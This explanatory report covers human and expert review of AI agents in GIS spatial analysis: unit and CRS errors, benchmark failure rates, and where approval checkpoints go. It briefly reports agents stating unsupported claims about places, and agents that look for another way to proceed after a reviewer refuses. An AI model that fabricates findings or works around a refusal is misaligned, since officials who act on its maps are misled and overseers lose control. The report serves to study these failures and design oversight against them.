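# Human and expert review of AI in spatial analysis and decisions

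## What AI does in spatial analysis and what a human in the loop is

Spatial analysis answers questions that depend on where things are, such as which homes a flood will reach or how many people live within walking distance of a park. Since the 1960s analysts have done this work with a geographic information system (GIS), software for storing, analysing and mapping data that have a location. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. Some plan and run an analysis from a written request, and others label what is visible in satellite, aerial or drone images. Officials act on the results, and a wrong map can send a rescue team to the wrong street. One common safeguard is to keep a "human in the loop", a phrase people use for several designs that differ mainly in what the person can stop.

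### A small analysis: homes near a park

Suppose a city wants to know which homes lie within 400 m of a park. A GIS stores the data for this in layers, which are mainly of two kinds. Vector layers represent things as points, lines and polygons, such as a point for each home, a line for each street and a polygon for the park. *Raster Data*, part of the manual for the free GIS QGIS, describes a raster layer as a grid of cells, each holding a value for the ground it covers. Satellite images are rasters, and so are population grids, in which each cell holds a count of residents.

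The analysis takes two geoprocessing steps, or operations on spatial data. The analyst draws a buffer, a zone extending 400 m out from the park's edge, and then overlays it on the homes to find those inside. The University of Twente's *Buffers* describes these steps as the usual form of a proximity analysis.

Both steps depend on the coordinate reference system (CRS), which ties coordinates to places on the Earth and sets their units. Some systems give latitude and longitude in degrees. Others project part of the globe onto a flat plane and typically measure in metres. Every projection distorts angles, distances or areas, according to QGIS's *Coordinate Reference Systems*, so an analyst who needs distances has to pick one that keeps them accurate in the area of interest. The choice matters because GIS software interprets a buffer distance in the layer's own units, which QGIS's *Vector Spatial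 Analysis (Buffers)* lists among the common problems. On a layer in degrees, "400" means 400 degrees, which is more than a full turn of the globe. Converting metres to degrees by hand is unreliable, because a degree of longitude covers less ground towards the poles. One second of latitude is about 31 m, so 400 m is roughly 0.0036 degrees. At 60° north, a buffer of 0.0036 degrees looks like a circle on a map drawn in degrees, but it reaches 400 m to the north and south and only about 200 m to the east and west.

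The United Nations runs a fuller version of this analysis for cities around the world. UN-Habitat's *SDG indicator metadata* (2022, updated 2025) sets the limit for convenient access to open public space at 400 m, about five minutes on foot. By 2024 the wider indicator had data for more than 1,500 cities. The method replaces the simple buffer with the area reachable on foot within 400 m along the streets, because a home may be close to a park but have no footbridge to it. This area is then overlaid with population data to estimate the share of residents with access. According to the metadata, the method assumes that every street is walkable unless local knowledge rules it out, that children and disabled people can walk the 400 m like anyone else, and that people are spread evenly over the buildings.

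A satellite image shows open land but not who owns it or who may use it. UN-Habitat therefore calls such land "potential" open public space until someone validates it by visiting or by asking people who know the city. Golf courses that charge for entry are excluded at this stage.

### Two kinds of AI

A GIS agent is a language model that plans and runs geoprocessing steps with software tools. *GIScience in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda for "autonomous GIS", demonstrates several. One agent, LLM-Find, downloaded the sidewalks, roads and schools of Columbia, South Carolina, in response to plain-language requests. The researchers gave a second agent, LLM-Geo, a written request to divide the length of sidewalks by the length of roads within 1 km of each school and draw a map for every school. The agent broke the task into steps, linked them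 so that the output of one fed the next, wrote a Python function for each and ran the whole program within five minutes. When a first run did not return the expected result, the agent debugged its own code. For a terrain analysis with another agent, GIS Copilot, the researchers included the conversion from degrees to metres in their request because the underlying model, GPT-4o, had little information about coordinate reference systems.

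GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer agents attempt more. Earlier agents executed single tasks, while *NORA* (2026) describes one meant to carry out a complete spatial research project. Realistic work is still hard for agents, and the best one in Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues' *GISAgentBench* (2026) completed about a third of the tasks.

An image-interpretation model only labels objects, land cover or change in satellite, aerial or drone images. For example, it might label a cell as flooded, a roof as collapsed, or a field as having been forest last year. It does not plan what happens next. *From Perception to Action* (Felicia, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the company AtlasPro AI, similarly distinguishes geospatial tools that output a forecast or a land-cover label from agents that plan, use tools and act on the results.

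Agents and image-interpretation models need different kinds of checking. The steps in an agent's analysis depend on each other, so one wrong unit makes the answer wrong for every home in the city, and a reviewer has to check the steps. An image-interpretation model may produce thousands of separate labels, some right and some wrong, so a reviewer can check a selection, although an unfamiliar region or sensor can make many labels wrong together. Many systems combine the two, since an agent can call an image-interpretation model as one of its tools. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of twelve benchmark studies, reports that the largest such agents have over a hundred tools to choose from.

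### From a map to a decision

In an evacuation after a river flood, for example, an image-interpretation model labels the flooded cells in a new satellite scene, and a GIS agent overlays them on the roads and the population grid. The duty officer receives a map of the districts that are cut off, with the number of residents in each, and decides whom to move first. Responders use rapid maps like this to route rescue teams and allocate aid. Angelidis and colleagues argue that a wrong map presented with confidence does more harm than a late map or a refusal to produce one.

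Permit decisions are slower. When an owner applies to build near a river with protected banks, the agent draws a buffer around the river, overlays the plot and returns a yes or a no. A planning officer then grants or refuses the application. A wrong buffer distance won't kill anyone, but the owner may lose the right to build because of a setting that neither the owner nor the officer ever saw.

In both cases, the person makes the decision at the end of a series of steps. If clouds hid one neighbourhood from the satellite, the number on the officer's screen already reflects the missing data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) treats oversight of the running system as the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. That window may last weeks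 for the permit and minutes for the evacuation.

### What each design lets the person stop

"Human in the loop" has a broad meaning and a strict one. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies the term to any AI system that includes human feedback or intervention in its operation, so it would cover someone correcting a few labels a month after the map was released. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* reserves it for cases in which a person approves each decision before anyone acts on it. The strict meaning is the one a designer can build, as a system that stops at a checkpoint and cannot proceed until a person decides. The checkpoint can come at the end, before the map leaves the office, or earlier, such as after the agent chooses its layers and before it draws the buffer.

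With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The work goes through unless the person notices a problem in time to stop it, and a map that has already reached the rescue team is hard to call back. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military uses of AI, describes a still weaker position, "over the loop", where the person has strategic oversight but may have less power to intervene or less information to act on. A supervisor who glances at a list of completed runs once a day is in roughly that position, regardless of their official role.

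An expert in the loop is a human-in-the-loop design in which the reviewer must have professional knowledge of the method or the place. The expert has the same power to halt the work as any other reviewer, but can recognise a wider range of errors. Any clerk would reject a blank map, but it takes a GIS analyst to see that someone set the buffer in degrees, and someone from the parks department to see that the largest "park" is a golf course. Different people can supply the knowledge of the method and of the place.

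Writers do not agree on the labels. In *Human-On-The-Loop*, a 2020 article mainly by staff of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Arthur, Ayers and colleagues recommended a human on the loop for imagery analysis, with machines doing the repetitive searching and people supplying context. They used "humans-out-of-the-loop" for automation that leaves people only to validate its results, a role many others would call in the loop. They worried that analysts who look at less imagery lose the ability to notice faint signs, which their judgement depends on. This is a fair worry about any checkpoint at the end of a pipeline, and a reason to judge each design mainly by what the reviewer can see and stop, with little weight given to its name.

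A formal power to stop the system may also be ineffective. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight: the system offers a means to intervene, the person has the information needed to judge the output, the person has the authority to overrule it, and the person's intentions fit the role. An "approve" button under a finished map meets only the first condition, at best. The reviewer of the park analysis would need at least the source and date of each layer, the CRS, the distance and the intermediate maps to meet the second. Even then, approval can become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

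### Levels of autonomy

How much the person has to do also depends on what the system can do alone. Li and colleagues grade this ability from Level 0 to Level 5, modeled on the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Offers tools for handling and displaying data | Every choice and every step, including finding the errors |
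| 1, routine-aware | Runs a sequence of steps that a person has defined | Designing the sequence, setting its parameters, fixing all but basic errors |
| 2, workflow-aware | Devises and runs the steps for a given task and given data | Supplying the data, dealing with gaps and inconsistencies, interpreting the result |
| 3, data-aware | Also finds, selects and prepares the data | Guiding the choice of data; checking that data, model, result and interpretation are reasonable |
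| 4, result-aware | Also assesses its results and revises steps, data or model | Limited oversight |
| 5, knowledge-aware | Also learns from past tasks and works without supervision | Stating the task and any context that the system cannot find |

The order follows how uncertain each task is. Buffers and overlays are well-defined operations that combine in highly structured ways, so a language model can propose a workable sequence fairly easily. It is harder to find a park layer that is current and covers the whole city, or to judge whether the final figure is believable. In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues placed all sixteen GIS agents and all three remote-sensing agents at Level 2. Some general data-science agents reached Level 3 or 4, but they worked on tables, which are simpler than spatial data. The language models behind such agents have improved a great deal since the survey.

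The scale measures only technical independence. Li and colleagues call it an "intervention" when a person has to correct a technical failure, and an "interaction" when a person supplies missing context, such as the budget for a sidewalk project. Even a Level 5 system may need interaction. Their definition of self-verification covers whether the data operations are correct and reasonable, but expressly excludes whether the results match what is on the ground. A Level 4 system could therefore refine its park map repeatedly and still count the golf course as a park.

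A system's level also doesn't determine who gives permission. A city can require a person to approve a Level 5 system's output, or publish maps from a Level 1 script without anyone checking them. Li and colleagues regard a human or expert in the loop as critical for reliability, and hold users responsible for how they interpret and act on the output.

What an agent is permitted to do needs a separate scale. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. A recent scale by Feng and colleagues defines its levels by the user's role, and Angelidis and colleagues adapt it to crisis mapping. An operator asks the agent to fetch scenes, a collaborator edits a flood map the agent has drafted, a consultant answers at checkpoints during a longer workflow, an approver signs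 off a product that is ready for release, and an observer only watches. "Level 4" on this scale means that a person approves the finished map, but in Li and colleagues' scheme it means that the system evaluates its own results, so a specification that uses the term must name the scale. Angelidis and colleagues conclude that the published evidence supports only the operator and collaborator roles. They would let an agent act without approval only on low-consequence sub-tasks, such as screening images for cloud.

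### The order of work

To build review into a pipeline, the designer first lists the ways it can fail, because a checkpoint helps only where an error can get through and a person could see it. Once the designer knows that errors in buffers come from their units and errors in park layers come from ownership, they can decide which steps wait for approval and which individual results go to a person. The errors to be caught at each check determine who should review there, such as a GIS analyst for the units and a local official for the ownership of the golf course. Someone must also be accountable for acting on the result and have the authority to refuse it. Finally, the designer measures how many errors remain after review and whether the reviewers are catching any, and returns to the list of failures if the results are poor.

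## Listing the ways an automated spatial analysis goes wrong

Errors can enter an automated spatial analysis at every stage, from the request through the data, the plan and the geoprocessing steps to the output. Some stop the run or leave no file, so the user knows at once. Others are silent errors, where the run finishes without an error message but the result is wrong. Silent errors matter most to someone designing a review, because nobody looks for them unless the design requires it.

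### From the request to the output

Requests can leave out details the agent needs. Pothuri and colleagues give the example of a request for all features inside a boundary, which doesn't specify whether to include features that touch the boundary. The agent has to choose, and either choice runs without an error message.

A missing number can do more harm. In *GISclaw*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in a system that lets them write and run Python code for spatial analysis. One task was to map the areas that no fire station covers. The reference solution used a service distance of 2,500 m, based on response-time standards. The models picked 500 to 1,000 m, and their uncovered areas came out three to five times too large. In a flood task, all six counted any land at or below zero elevation as flooded, while the reference solution set the limit at −200 cm. A newer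 model may know more about fire services and floods, but an agent that cannot find the standard a particular city follows still has to ask or guess.

The input data can also have defects. Pothuri and colleagues collected layers from public data portals for six areas, five in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Fourteen of their twenty raster layers had coordinates in degrees, including six of the seven elevation models, and some file names gave a resolution that did not match the grid in the file. Rasters also use a special "NoData" value to mark cells without a measurement. If a tool reads that value as zero, the average of 10, 12 and a missing cell falls from 11 to 7.3, which still looks plausible. In vector layers, neighbouring parcels may overlap, so adding up their areas counts some land twice. A land-cover layer produced by an image-interpretation model also includes that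 model's mistakes.

At the planning stage, the agent decides which operations to run and in what order. The most common ordering mistake Pothuri and colleagues found was computing slope from an elevation raster before changing the cell size, instead of after. Each operation is valid by itself, so the tools return results even in the wrong order. An agent may also choose a tool whose name fits the request but which does the wrong calculation. For example, counting the parks in each district requires a spatial join that aggregates, but a plain join can return a separate row for every pair of park and district.

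Dividing a plan among several agents adds handovers, where errors can enter. In *GeoDisaster*, a benchmark of disaster analysis, Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026) warn that free-form instructions from a coordinating agent to a specialist agent can cause "silent spatial errors", because nothing defines which outputs are invalid. Their system attaches a specification to each handover that states the required output type and supporting evidence, and software checks the result against this specification. Such a check catches a missing layer, but a buffer of the wrong width could still pass.

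A single step can go wrong through its units, its parameters or its filters. The standard coordinate system for New York City measures in feet, so a buffer of "400" intended as 400 m reaches only 122 m. This is much harder to notice than a buffer of 400 degrees, because the map still shows a neat zone around every park. Filters can fail because of capitalization. In one of the GISclaw tasks, a model printed a column that contained the value "RURAL" and then filtered for "Rural", which selects nothing.

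The tool itself may also be at fault. One GISclaw task required computing a vegetation index from certain bands of a satellite image, each of which is a grid of values for one range of wavelengths. The system's loading function returned a single grid instead of the stack of grids the agent expected, so the command meant to fetch a band fetched one row of pixels. The calculation continued with the wrong values and gave no error message. GPT-5.4 detected that the values were wrong but did not find the cause in 35 rounds. After Han and colleagues fixed the function, the same model finished the task in three rounds.

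The file an agent delivers at the end may be incomplete, which is easier to overlook than a missing file. In Pothuri and colleagues' tests, the agents' outputs contained on average between 83% and 89% of the rows they should have, depending on the model. If a district's row is missing, the gap is visible on a map but not in a city-wide total.

Whether anyone notices an error can depend on the form of the output. In the flood task, several models labelled coordinates from the Dutch national system, which are in metres, as latitude and longitude. The layers no longer lined up, so the overlay failed silently and produced a nearly blank map. Anyone who opens that map will see that something is wrong, but a program that reads only the flooded area would record little or no flooding.

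### A worked example: slope on a grid in degrees

Suppose a city at 40° north wants to find vacant plots where the ground slopes less than 10%. Slope is the rise divided by the horizontal distance. The cells in the elevation raster are one arc-second (0.000278 degrees) apart, or about 31 m from north to south. If the ground rises 3 m from one cell to the next one north, the true slope is 3 ÷ 31, or 9.7%, just inside the limit.

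A slope tool that treats horizontal degrees as metres divides 3 by 0.000278 and gets about 10,800, or 1,080,000%. As an angle this is 89.995°, which is almost vertical. Even a rise of one centimetre comes out at more than 88°. The tool gives no error message because the division is valid arithmetic.

The mistake is obvious on a slope map, which shows the whole city as a cliff except for perfectly level surfaces such as lakes. But the planning officer may never see that map. The agent goes on to select the cells with a slope under 10%, overlay them on the vacant plots and report the suitable area in hectares. If the city is hilly, the officer could plausibly believe that it has almost no suitable land.

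A common fix makes the error harder to find. Slope tools often accept a factor that converts between vertical and horizontal units, and the agent can enter the number of metres in a degree of latitude, about 111,000. This corrects slopes that run north and south. But degrees of longitude are shorter, and at 40° north, cells that lie side by side are only about 24 m apart. A rise of 3 m between them is a slope of nearly 13%, but the tool returns 9.7%. The tool understates every slope that faces east or west, so some plots pass that should fail. Because the slope map looks normal, a reviewer would have to check the elevation layer's CRS to find the error. Projecting the elevation data to metres before computing the slope avoids both errors.

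### How often agents fail

Pothuri and colleagues built their benchmark from questions that GIS practitioners had asked on the forum GIS Stack Exchange. They filtered about 110,000 threads down to 349 tasks and moved each task to new places and data so that an agent could not repeat a published answer. One task, similar to the park analysis, is to draw a 400 m buffer around each census tract in New York City and calculate the share of it that parks cover. The agents had 128 tools and up to 50 tool calls per task. The reference solutions took 11.7 calls on average and 43 at most.

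An agent solved a task only if its output file matched the correct one, with no partial credit. Values had to agree to within 0.01%, which is 4 cm in 400 m. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 29.5%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.5% and GPT-5.4 22.9%. Two smaller open models solved 17.8% and 12.3%. Yet the agents performed between 68% and 83% of the required operations. Part of the gap arises because an operation counted as performed even if its parameters or layers were wrong, as with a buffer of the wrong width.

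Pothuri and colleagues sorted 1,381 failed runs by cause. A run could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. These are the main ones:

| Cause | Share of failed runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 28.3% | A required operation never ran |
| Wrong order | 18.4% | The right operations ran in the wrong sequence |
| Repeated work | 14.4% | The agent repeated or undid steps without getting closer |
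| Unexplained | 14.1% | All required operations ran in a valid order, but the output was wrong |
| Failure by every model | 13.8% | All agents failed alike, so the task itself may be at fault |
| Wrong tool | 13.4% | The tool sounded right but computed something else |
| No output | 9.9% | The agent computed much of the answer but never wrote the file |
| Wrong parameter or formula | 7.8% | An error inside a single call |
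| Unrecovered tool failure | 3.4% | A tool failed and the agent found no way around it |
| CRS or reprojection gap | 2.8% | A necessary change of coordinate system was missing |
| No cause assigned | 16.8% | The notes on the run did not identify a cause |

Only the missing outputs and the unrecovered tool failures would be obvious to a user who knew nothing about GIS, and together they account for at most 13% of the failed runs. Most of the identified causes lie in the plan, which suggests that a reviewer should read the list of steps before the individual settings. But the figures for parameters and coordinate systems may be too low, because runs were "unexplained" if the sequence of tool names showed nothing wrong, and a bad parameter would not show up in that sequence.

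GIS experts had also tagged each task in advance with the pitfalls it contained. The success rates below pool all six agents.

| Pitfall in the task | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid or overlapping geometry | 113 | 15.2% |
| Mismatched coordinate systems | 244 | 22.0% |
| Cells without data | 90 | 24.1% |
| Ambiguous boundaries | 180 | about 27% |
| Mixed units | 47 | about 27% |
| All tasks | 349 | 23.8% |

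Geometry stands out because tasks without that tag had a success rate of about 28%, nearly twice the rate for tasks with it, although many tasks had several tags and the difference may have other causes. The reassuring result for units may not hold in practice, because the requests in the published examples are unusually explicit. One defined a mile as 1,609.344 m, specified the CRS for the measurement, and included points exactly on the boundary. Planning officers will rarely give this much detail. The benchmark also gave the agents their data files, so its scores leave out errors from choosing an outdated or incomplete layer.

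In other respects the scores are too harsh. One task asked for a point inside each neighbourhood of the San Francisco Bay Area. DeepSeek V4 Pro placed its points before changing the coordinate system, while the reference solution placed them afterwards, so the points differed. Both sets lay inside the neighbourhoods, as the task required, but the agent failed. On a separate measure of closeness from 0 to 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.66, so many failed outputs were partly right. Whether a partly right output is good enough depends on the decision. An error of 0.02% in the size of a flooded area will not change an evacuation, but a missing district could.

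Pothuri and colleagues ran each task only once per model, but repeated runs can differ widely. When Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 the same mineral-mapping task three times with identical settings, its maps scored 1, 3 and 5 out of 5 for completing the task. An office that has checked one run therefore can't assume the next will be of similar quality.

Stronger models already existed when the benchmark appeared in August 2026. Pothuri and colleagues excluded one of them, Claude Fable 5, from the test because it had written the reference solutions. The best available agent would probably have scored above 32.7%.

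### What experts found after the automated checks

Claude Fable 5 wrote the reference solutions. Unlike the tested agents, it could open the input data directly and use any Python code to work out what the answer should be. Software then checked that each solution used real tools with valid arguments and that each step's output existed when a later step needed it. Finally, each solution had to run and produce a file in the required format.

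Three GIS experts, all among the paper's authors, then traced the solutions step by step, inspected the intermediate outputs and looked at the resulting maps. They found several kinds of defect that the software had passed:

- a calculation that used a column which no earlier step had produced, so that the result was zero or empty throughout
- areas and distances measured in degrees
- slope computed on elevation data that nobody had projected
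- an output that depended on a column name missing from the request
- rows matched with the wrong neighbour or cut off at the end
- shapes measured before the repair of their geometry instead of after it

In every case the solution had run successfully and produced a plausible output. The automated checks could confirm that a solution was well formed, but not that it computed the intended quantity. The experts could tell because they knew what each intermediate layer should look like. Pothuri and colleagues list the kinds of defect without saying how often each occurred, and nobody measured how many the experts missed, so the exercise shows what expert review can catch but not how reliably.

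The review also took a lot of work, because the experts checked every step in the 349 released solutions, about 4,000 in total. An office that runs analyses every day cannot review every step and has to choose a few checkpoints instead.

### Failures of newer models

*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one of two later benchmarks, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on finding places and planning trips in six cities. The best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed 27.8% of the tasks. The tasks involve searching and routing but no buffers or overlays, so this figure is not comparable with the 32.7% above.

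In 37.3% of the failures, the largest group, the agent made claims about places that nothing in its searches supported. In another 20.4% it failed to turn the request into a suitable search, and in 16.1% it failed to check which candidate met the conditions. A language model assigned these causes and a second pass reviewed them, so the exact shares are uncertain. In a GIS analysis, an example of the first kind of failure would be an agent stating the date of a park layer without having looked it up, which an officer reading the report would have no reason to doubt.

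Zhou and colleagues also changed conditions while the agents were working, such as by slowing traffic on a route or closing a restaurant. On 149 matched tasks, the average success rate fell from 19.1% to 5.7%. After a relevant change, agents queried the affected information again in only about a fifth of the runs. Even when they picked up every relevant change, they reached the right decision in fewer than half of the runs. This kind of silent error is serious for an evacuation map, because a road may flood after the agent has loaded the road layer.

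*OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested even newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on operating scientific software through the screen, keyboard and mouse. GPT-6 Astra did best on the geographic tasks, averaging about 69% with partial credit. There were only six of these tasks, all in QGIS, so one task could change the average by up to 17 points.

Across all scientific fields in the benchmark, 61% of the 1,100 runs that fell short of full credit ended without the required file, and 36% delivered a file with wrong content. The four strongest models failed to deliver the file in 1% to 25% of their runs, compared with 60% to 78% for five weaker ones. As agents improve, the obvious failures seem to disappear first. If the same holds for GIS work, an office that upgrades its agent will see fewer failures, but a larger share of them will be silent.

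### Benchmarks that score something else

Some published success rates for GIS agents are far higher, mainly because they measure whether the agent completed the task. In tests by Han and colleagues, completion had almost nothing to do with the quality of the work. They counted all 150 runs of GPT-5.4 in their main setup as successes, but the same runs averaged 0.56 on their scale from 0 to 1 for output accuracy. Some of the shortfall was cosmetic, such as missing legends, but some maps also left out part of the area. In another experiment, they withheld the expert's outline of the steps from DeepSeek V3.2. The model completed 48 of 50 tasks without the outline and 47 with it, but its combined score for completion, output quality and method was clearly lower without it.

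Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) drew those 50 tasks from GIS tutorials and research papers for *GeoAnalystBench*. Their own evaluation measures whether a model's workflow is valid and how closely its steps and code resemble an expert's. The small model GPT-4o-mini produced valid workflows 95% of the time, which is a useful result about planning. But code similarity is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Two programs can draw the same buffer with different functions and share hardly any text, while a program that wrongly sets the distance to 4000 m instead of 400 m differs from the correct one by a single character.

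*GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to practice because its agents run 117 real tools on 53 tasks and can react to error messages. The scoring compares each agent's tool calls and parameters with a reference, which would reveal the 4,000 m value. A vision-language model also compares the final map with the correct one, which covers design problems that an exact match of data files would miss. But a map that shades districts in five colours looks the same if every value is 2% too high, and a missing footbridge may change only a few pixels.

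A buyer who reads that an agent "succeeds" 95% of the time should ask what counted as success. When a decision depends on a number or a list of addresses, the only direct evidence that the agent was right comes from comparing its output data with a correct answer.

### How errors compound

Small error rates add up over a chain of steps. If each step has an independent 3% chance of an unnoticed error, an analysis of twelve steps, about the average in Pothuri and colleagues' benchmark, has about a 69% chance (0.97^12) of containing no errors. With 43 steps, the length of the benchmark's longest reference solution, the chance falls to about 27%. For 95% of twelve-step runs to be right, the error rate per step would have to fall to about 0.4%.

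The 3% error rate per step and the independence of errors are both assumptions. Real errors tend to cluster, since an agent that misreads the CRS may get the buffer, the areas and the distances wrong. For the same error rate per step, clustering leaves more runs without errors, so the true share of error-free runs could be well above 69%, but the runs that do fail contain several errors each. Some errors also don't affect the decision, such as a buffer that is slightly too wide in a place where nobody lives.

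Checking a single step helps little when all twelve are equally likely to fail. If a reviewer makes one step perfect, the share of correct runs rises only from 69% to 72%. Suppose instead that one step, such as the choice of the park layer, has a 15% error rate and the other eleven have 1.5% each. About 72% of runs are correct without review, and a perfect check of the weak step raises this to 85%. A designer therefore needs a rough frequency for each failure in the list, which an office can estimate by tracing a sample of its own runs by hand, as the three experts did.

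## Choosing the points at which a person must approve

An analysis can stop for approval at six points: the wording of the request, the choice of data, the plan, the intermediate maps, the final output and the action taken on it. Early corrections take little work because nothing has run, but the reviewer can judge only the proposed analysis. At the end, the reviewer can see the results, but a wrong unit or an incomplete layer may no longer be visible in them.

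### What a person can see at each point

A person can see what is missing from a request, such as the service distance for a fire station. Supplying it takes a minute if the requester is at their desk, but an overnight run can be held up until morning. Hao and Cai, in *Characterizing Machine Guidance in Geospatial Analysis*, imagine a public health analyst looking for Wisconsin counties that are densely populated and have many "food deserts", areas with poor access to food. The request gives no numbers for "densely" or "many", and someone new to GIS may not realize that the agent will choose both thresholds.

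The agent can resolve such gaps by asking a clarifying question or drawing the alternatives. *Beyond Conversations* (2026) compared the two methods in a study of 24 people who edited 3D shapes in virtual reality. Fifteen found graphical previews more helpful, six preferred clarifying questions, and some complained that the questions slowed them down. These preferences don't show which method prevents more errors. But a planner could easily choose between two drawings of the area around a park, one with distance measured in a straight line and the other with distance measured along the streets.

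Once the agent has chosen its data, the reviewer can check the source, date and extent of each layer. Replacing a layer is easy at this stage but requires a full rerun later. The checkpoint only helps, though, if it covers the right problems. The research agent *NORA* pauses before downloads that are very large or need a login, and before it substitutes synthetic data for real data. In a study of house elevations in North Wildwood, New Jersey, it took its building data from OpenStreetMap, a free map edited by volunteers, which lacked many of the town's buildings. None of the conditions for a pause covered an incomplete layer, so the agent continued without detecting the gap, which affected every later statistic. In another study, the agent reported that a download of Atlanta crime data had failed, and the researcher supplied the official file. Software can easily detect a missing file, but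 someone who knows the area has to check whether the data is complete.

The plan lists the operations, their order and their settings. A GIS analyst can spot a missing step or a buffer wrongly set in feet within minutes, before the agent has computed anything. Most of the identified causes of failure in Pothuri and colleagues' benchmark lay in the plan, so this is a promising point at which to require approval. However, involving users had mixed results in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people worked with agents on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights. Their involvement helped to repair poor plans and errors in execution. But plausible plans misled them into trusting agents that were wrong, the work was mentally demanding, and in some tasks their involvement made the plan worse. The participants were not experts reviewing GIS plans, so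 these problems may be smaller among analysts. Still, a plan that someone has edited by hand should go through the automated checks again.

Intermediate maps reveal errors that are not visible in a plan, such as a slope map that shows a whole city as a cliff, or layers that do not line up. A reviewer can often spot these errors at a glance, and the agent then has to redo only the steps since the last good map. Most of the delay comes from waiting for a reviewer.

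A reviewer who checks the final output sees what the decision-maker will see, and can notice an implausible total or a missing district. But correcting an error at this stage means finding its cause and rerunning much of the analysis while the decision waits. A wrong answer can also be hard to notice on a tidy map. *MapReason-OSM* (2026), a benchmark of street-map reading, warns that a model may read labels well and still propose a route the wrong way down a one-way street.

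When someone is about to act on a map, any error in it is hard to fix, but the office can still avoid the loss by not acting. The reviewer needs to know who will receive the result and whether anyone can undo the action. An office can withdraw a draft permit letter, but not an evacuation alert that has reached ten thousand phones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing both facts in the approval prompt. The same study notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal, so a reviewer who rejects a map should block its release entirely rather than refuse a single command.

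### Published designs

*ANASSA* (Papantoniou and Hilton, September 2026) describes an architecture for spatial agents with six steps: sensing, reasoning, planning, validation, execution and learning. It puts human checkpoints at planning and validation, and makes approval depend on risk and policy. A person must authorize high-consequence work before it runs or is released. Lower-risk work may proceed within agreed limits if it passes the automated checks and leaves a log. Validation can return "conflicting authoritative evidence" or "insufficient evidence" as well as pass or fail. This helps a reviewer distinguish a conflict that needs judgement, such as two official flood maps that disagree, from a failed calculation that needs repair. The paper specifies the architecture but does not test it.

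*Agentic AI Orchestration Framework for Spatial Intelligence* (Papantoniou and Hilton, October 2026) describes a version in use in a supply chain. It tracks refrigerated containers over sea and land and checks their routes against hazards. Both approvals are mandatory here. A person must approve the proposed tools and settings before any geoprocessing step runs, and the checked results before publication. If the results are rejected, the work returns to planning with a reason code. In one example, a road restriction used for the inland route had expired. Software stopped the run, the agent planned another route, and the run continued after a new approval.

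During a three-month trial, the time from stating an objective to an approved decision was 60% shorter than with the earlier manual workflow, including the time spent on both mandatory approvals. The share of published claims without supporting references was 25% lower. The trial suggests that automation can still save time when two approvals are required, but it can't show whether reviewers caught any problems. There was no control group, the system introduced several safeguards at once, and the researchers didn't record how often reviewers rejected something or how long work waited for them. Papantoniou and Hilton propose a better test, which would make the approvals advisory and compare the errors and delays.

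*GeoAI Agency Primitives* (Zaytar, Sawahn and colleagues, 2026), an April concept paper by researchers at Microsoft and NASA Harvest, describes a design in which users must approve an AI agent's edits to a map. The agent suggests a building outline or a crop label, which enters the map layer only after the user has reviewed and committed it. The user can also inspect the planned operations before they run. Limits on computing split large jobs into parts, so the user can check partial results and stop early. The design suits maps made of many separate objects. However, users may accept suggestions in batches, and someone who accepts two thousand outlines with one click has hardly reviewed them. Zaytar and colleagues therefore propose measuring how far accepted suggestions shift the errors in the finished map. They leave building and testing the design to future work.

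| Point | ANASSA framework | ANASSA deployment | GeoAI Agency Primitives | *NORA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No set checkpoint | No set checkpoint | No set checkpoint | Intake interview |
| Data | Automated checks | Automated checks | User sets area and period | Approval for restricted or large downloads and for synthetic data |
| Plan | Approval if risk or policy requires it | Mandatory approval | User can inspect it | User chooses the research idea |
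| Intermediate results | Automated checks | Automated checks | User can review partial results and stop | User gives guidance in each review round |
| Final output | Approval if risk or policy requires it | Mandatory approval | User commits or rejects suggestions | Approval of the report |
| Action | Agent publishes and notifies | Agent publishes and notifies | User exports the map | Approval before submission |
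| Evidence | None | Three-month trial without a control group | None | Three case studies |

In both versions of ANASSA, once a person approves the output, the agent publishes the map and notifies people without asking again. That may be fine for a freight dashboard. In an evacuation, the analyst who can vouch for the map is often not the officer with the authority to order people out of their homes, so publishing the map and notifying people should require a separate approval.

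The case studies of *NORA* also show that checkpoints alone are not enough, because a person needs to be able to interrupt between them. Researchers intervened about a dozen times in the elevation study, seven times in the crime study and five times in a study of hollows in the land surface. Some interventions answered a request from the agent. When it asked for a key to download elevation data, for instance, the researcher refused and told it to use the elevations already stored with the street images. Others, such as pointing the agent to the right code, had nothing to do with a set checkpoint.

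Felicia and colleagues recommend storing each expert correction so that the agent can learn from it. This avoids repeated work, but if a correction is wrong, the agent would repeat the mistake. The ANASSA deployment requires a log of every setting that such learning changes, and the agent cannot loosen its own approval gates.

### What software can check first

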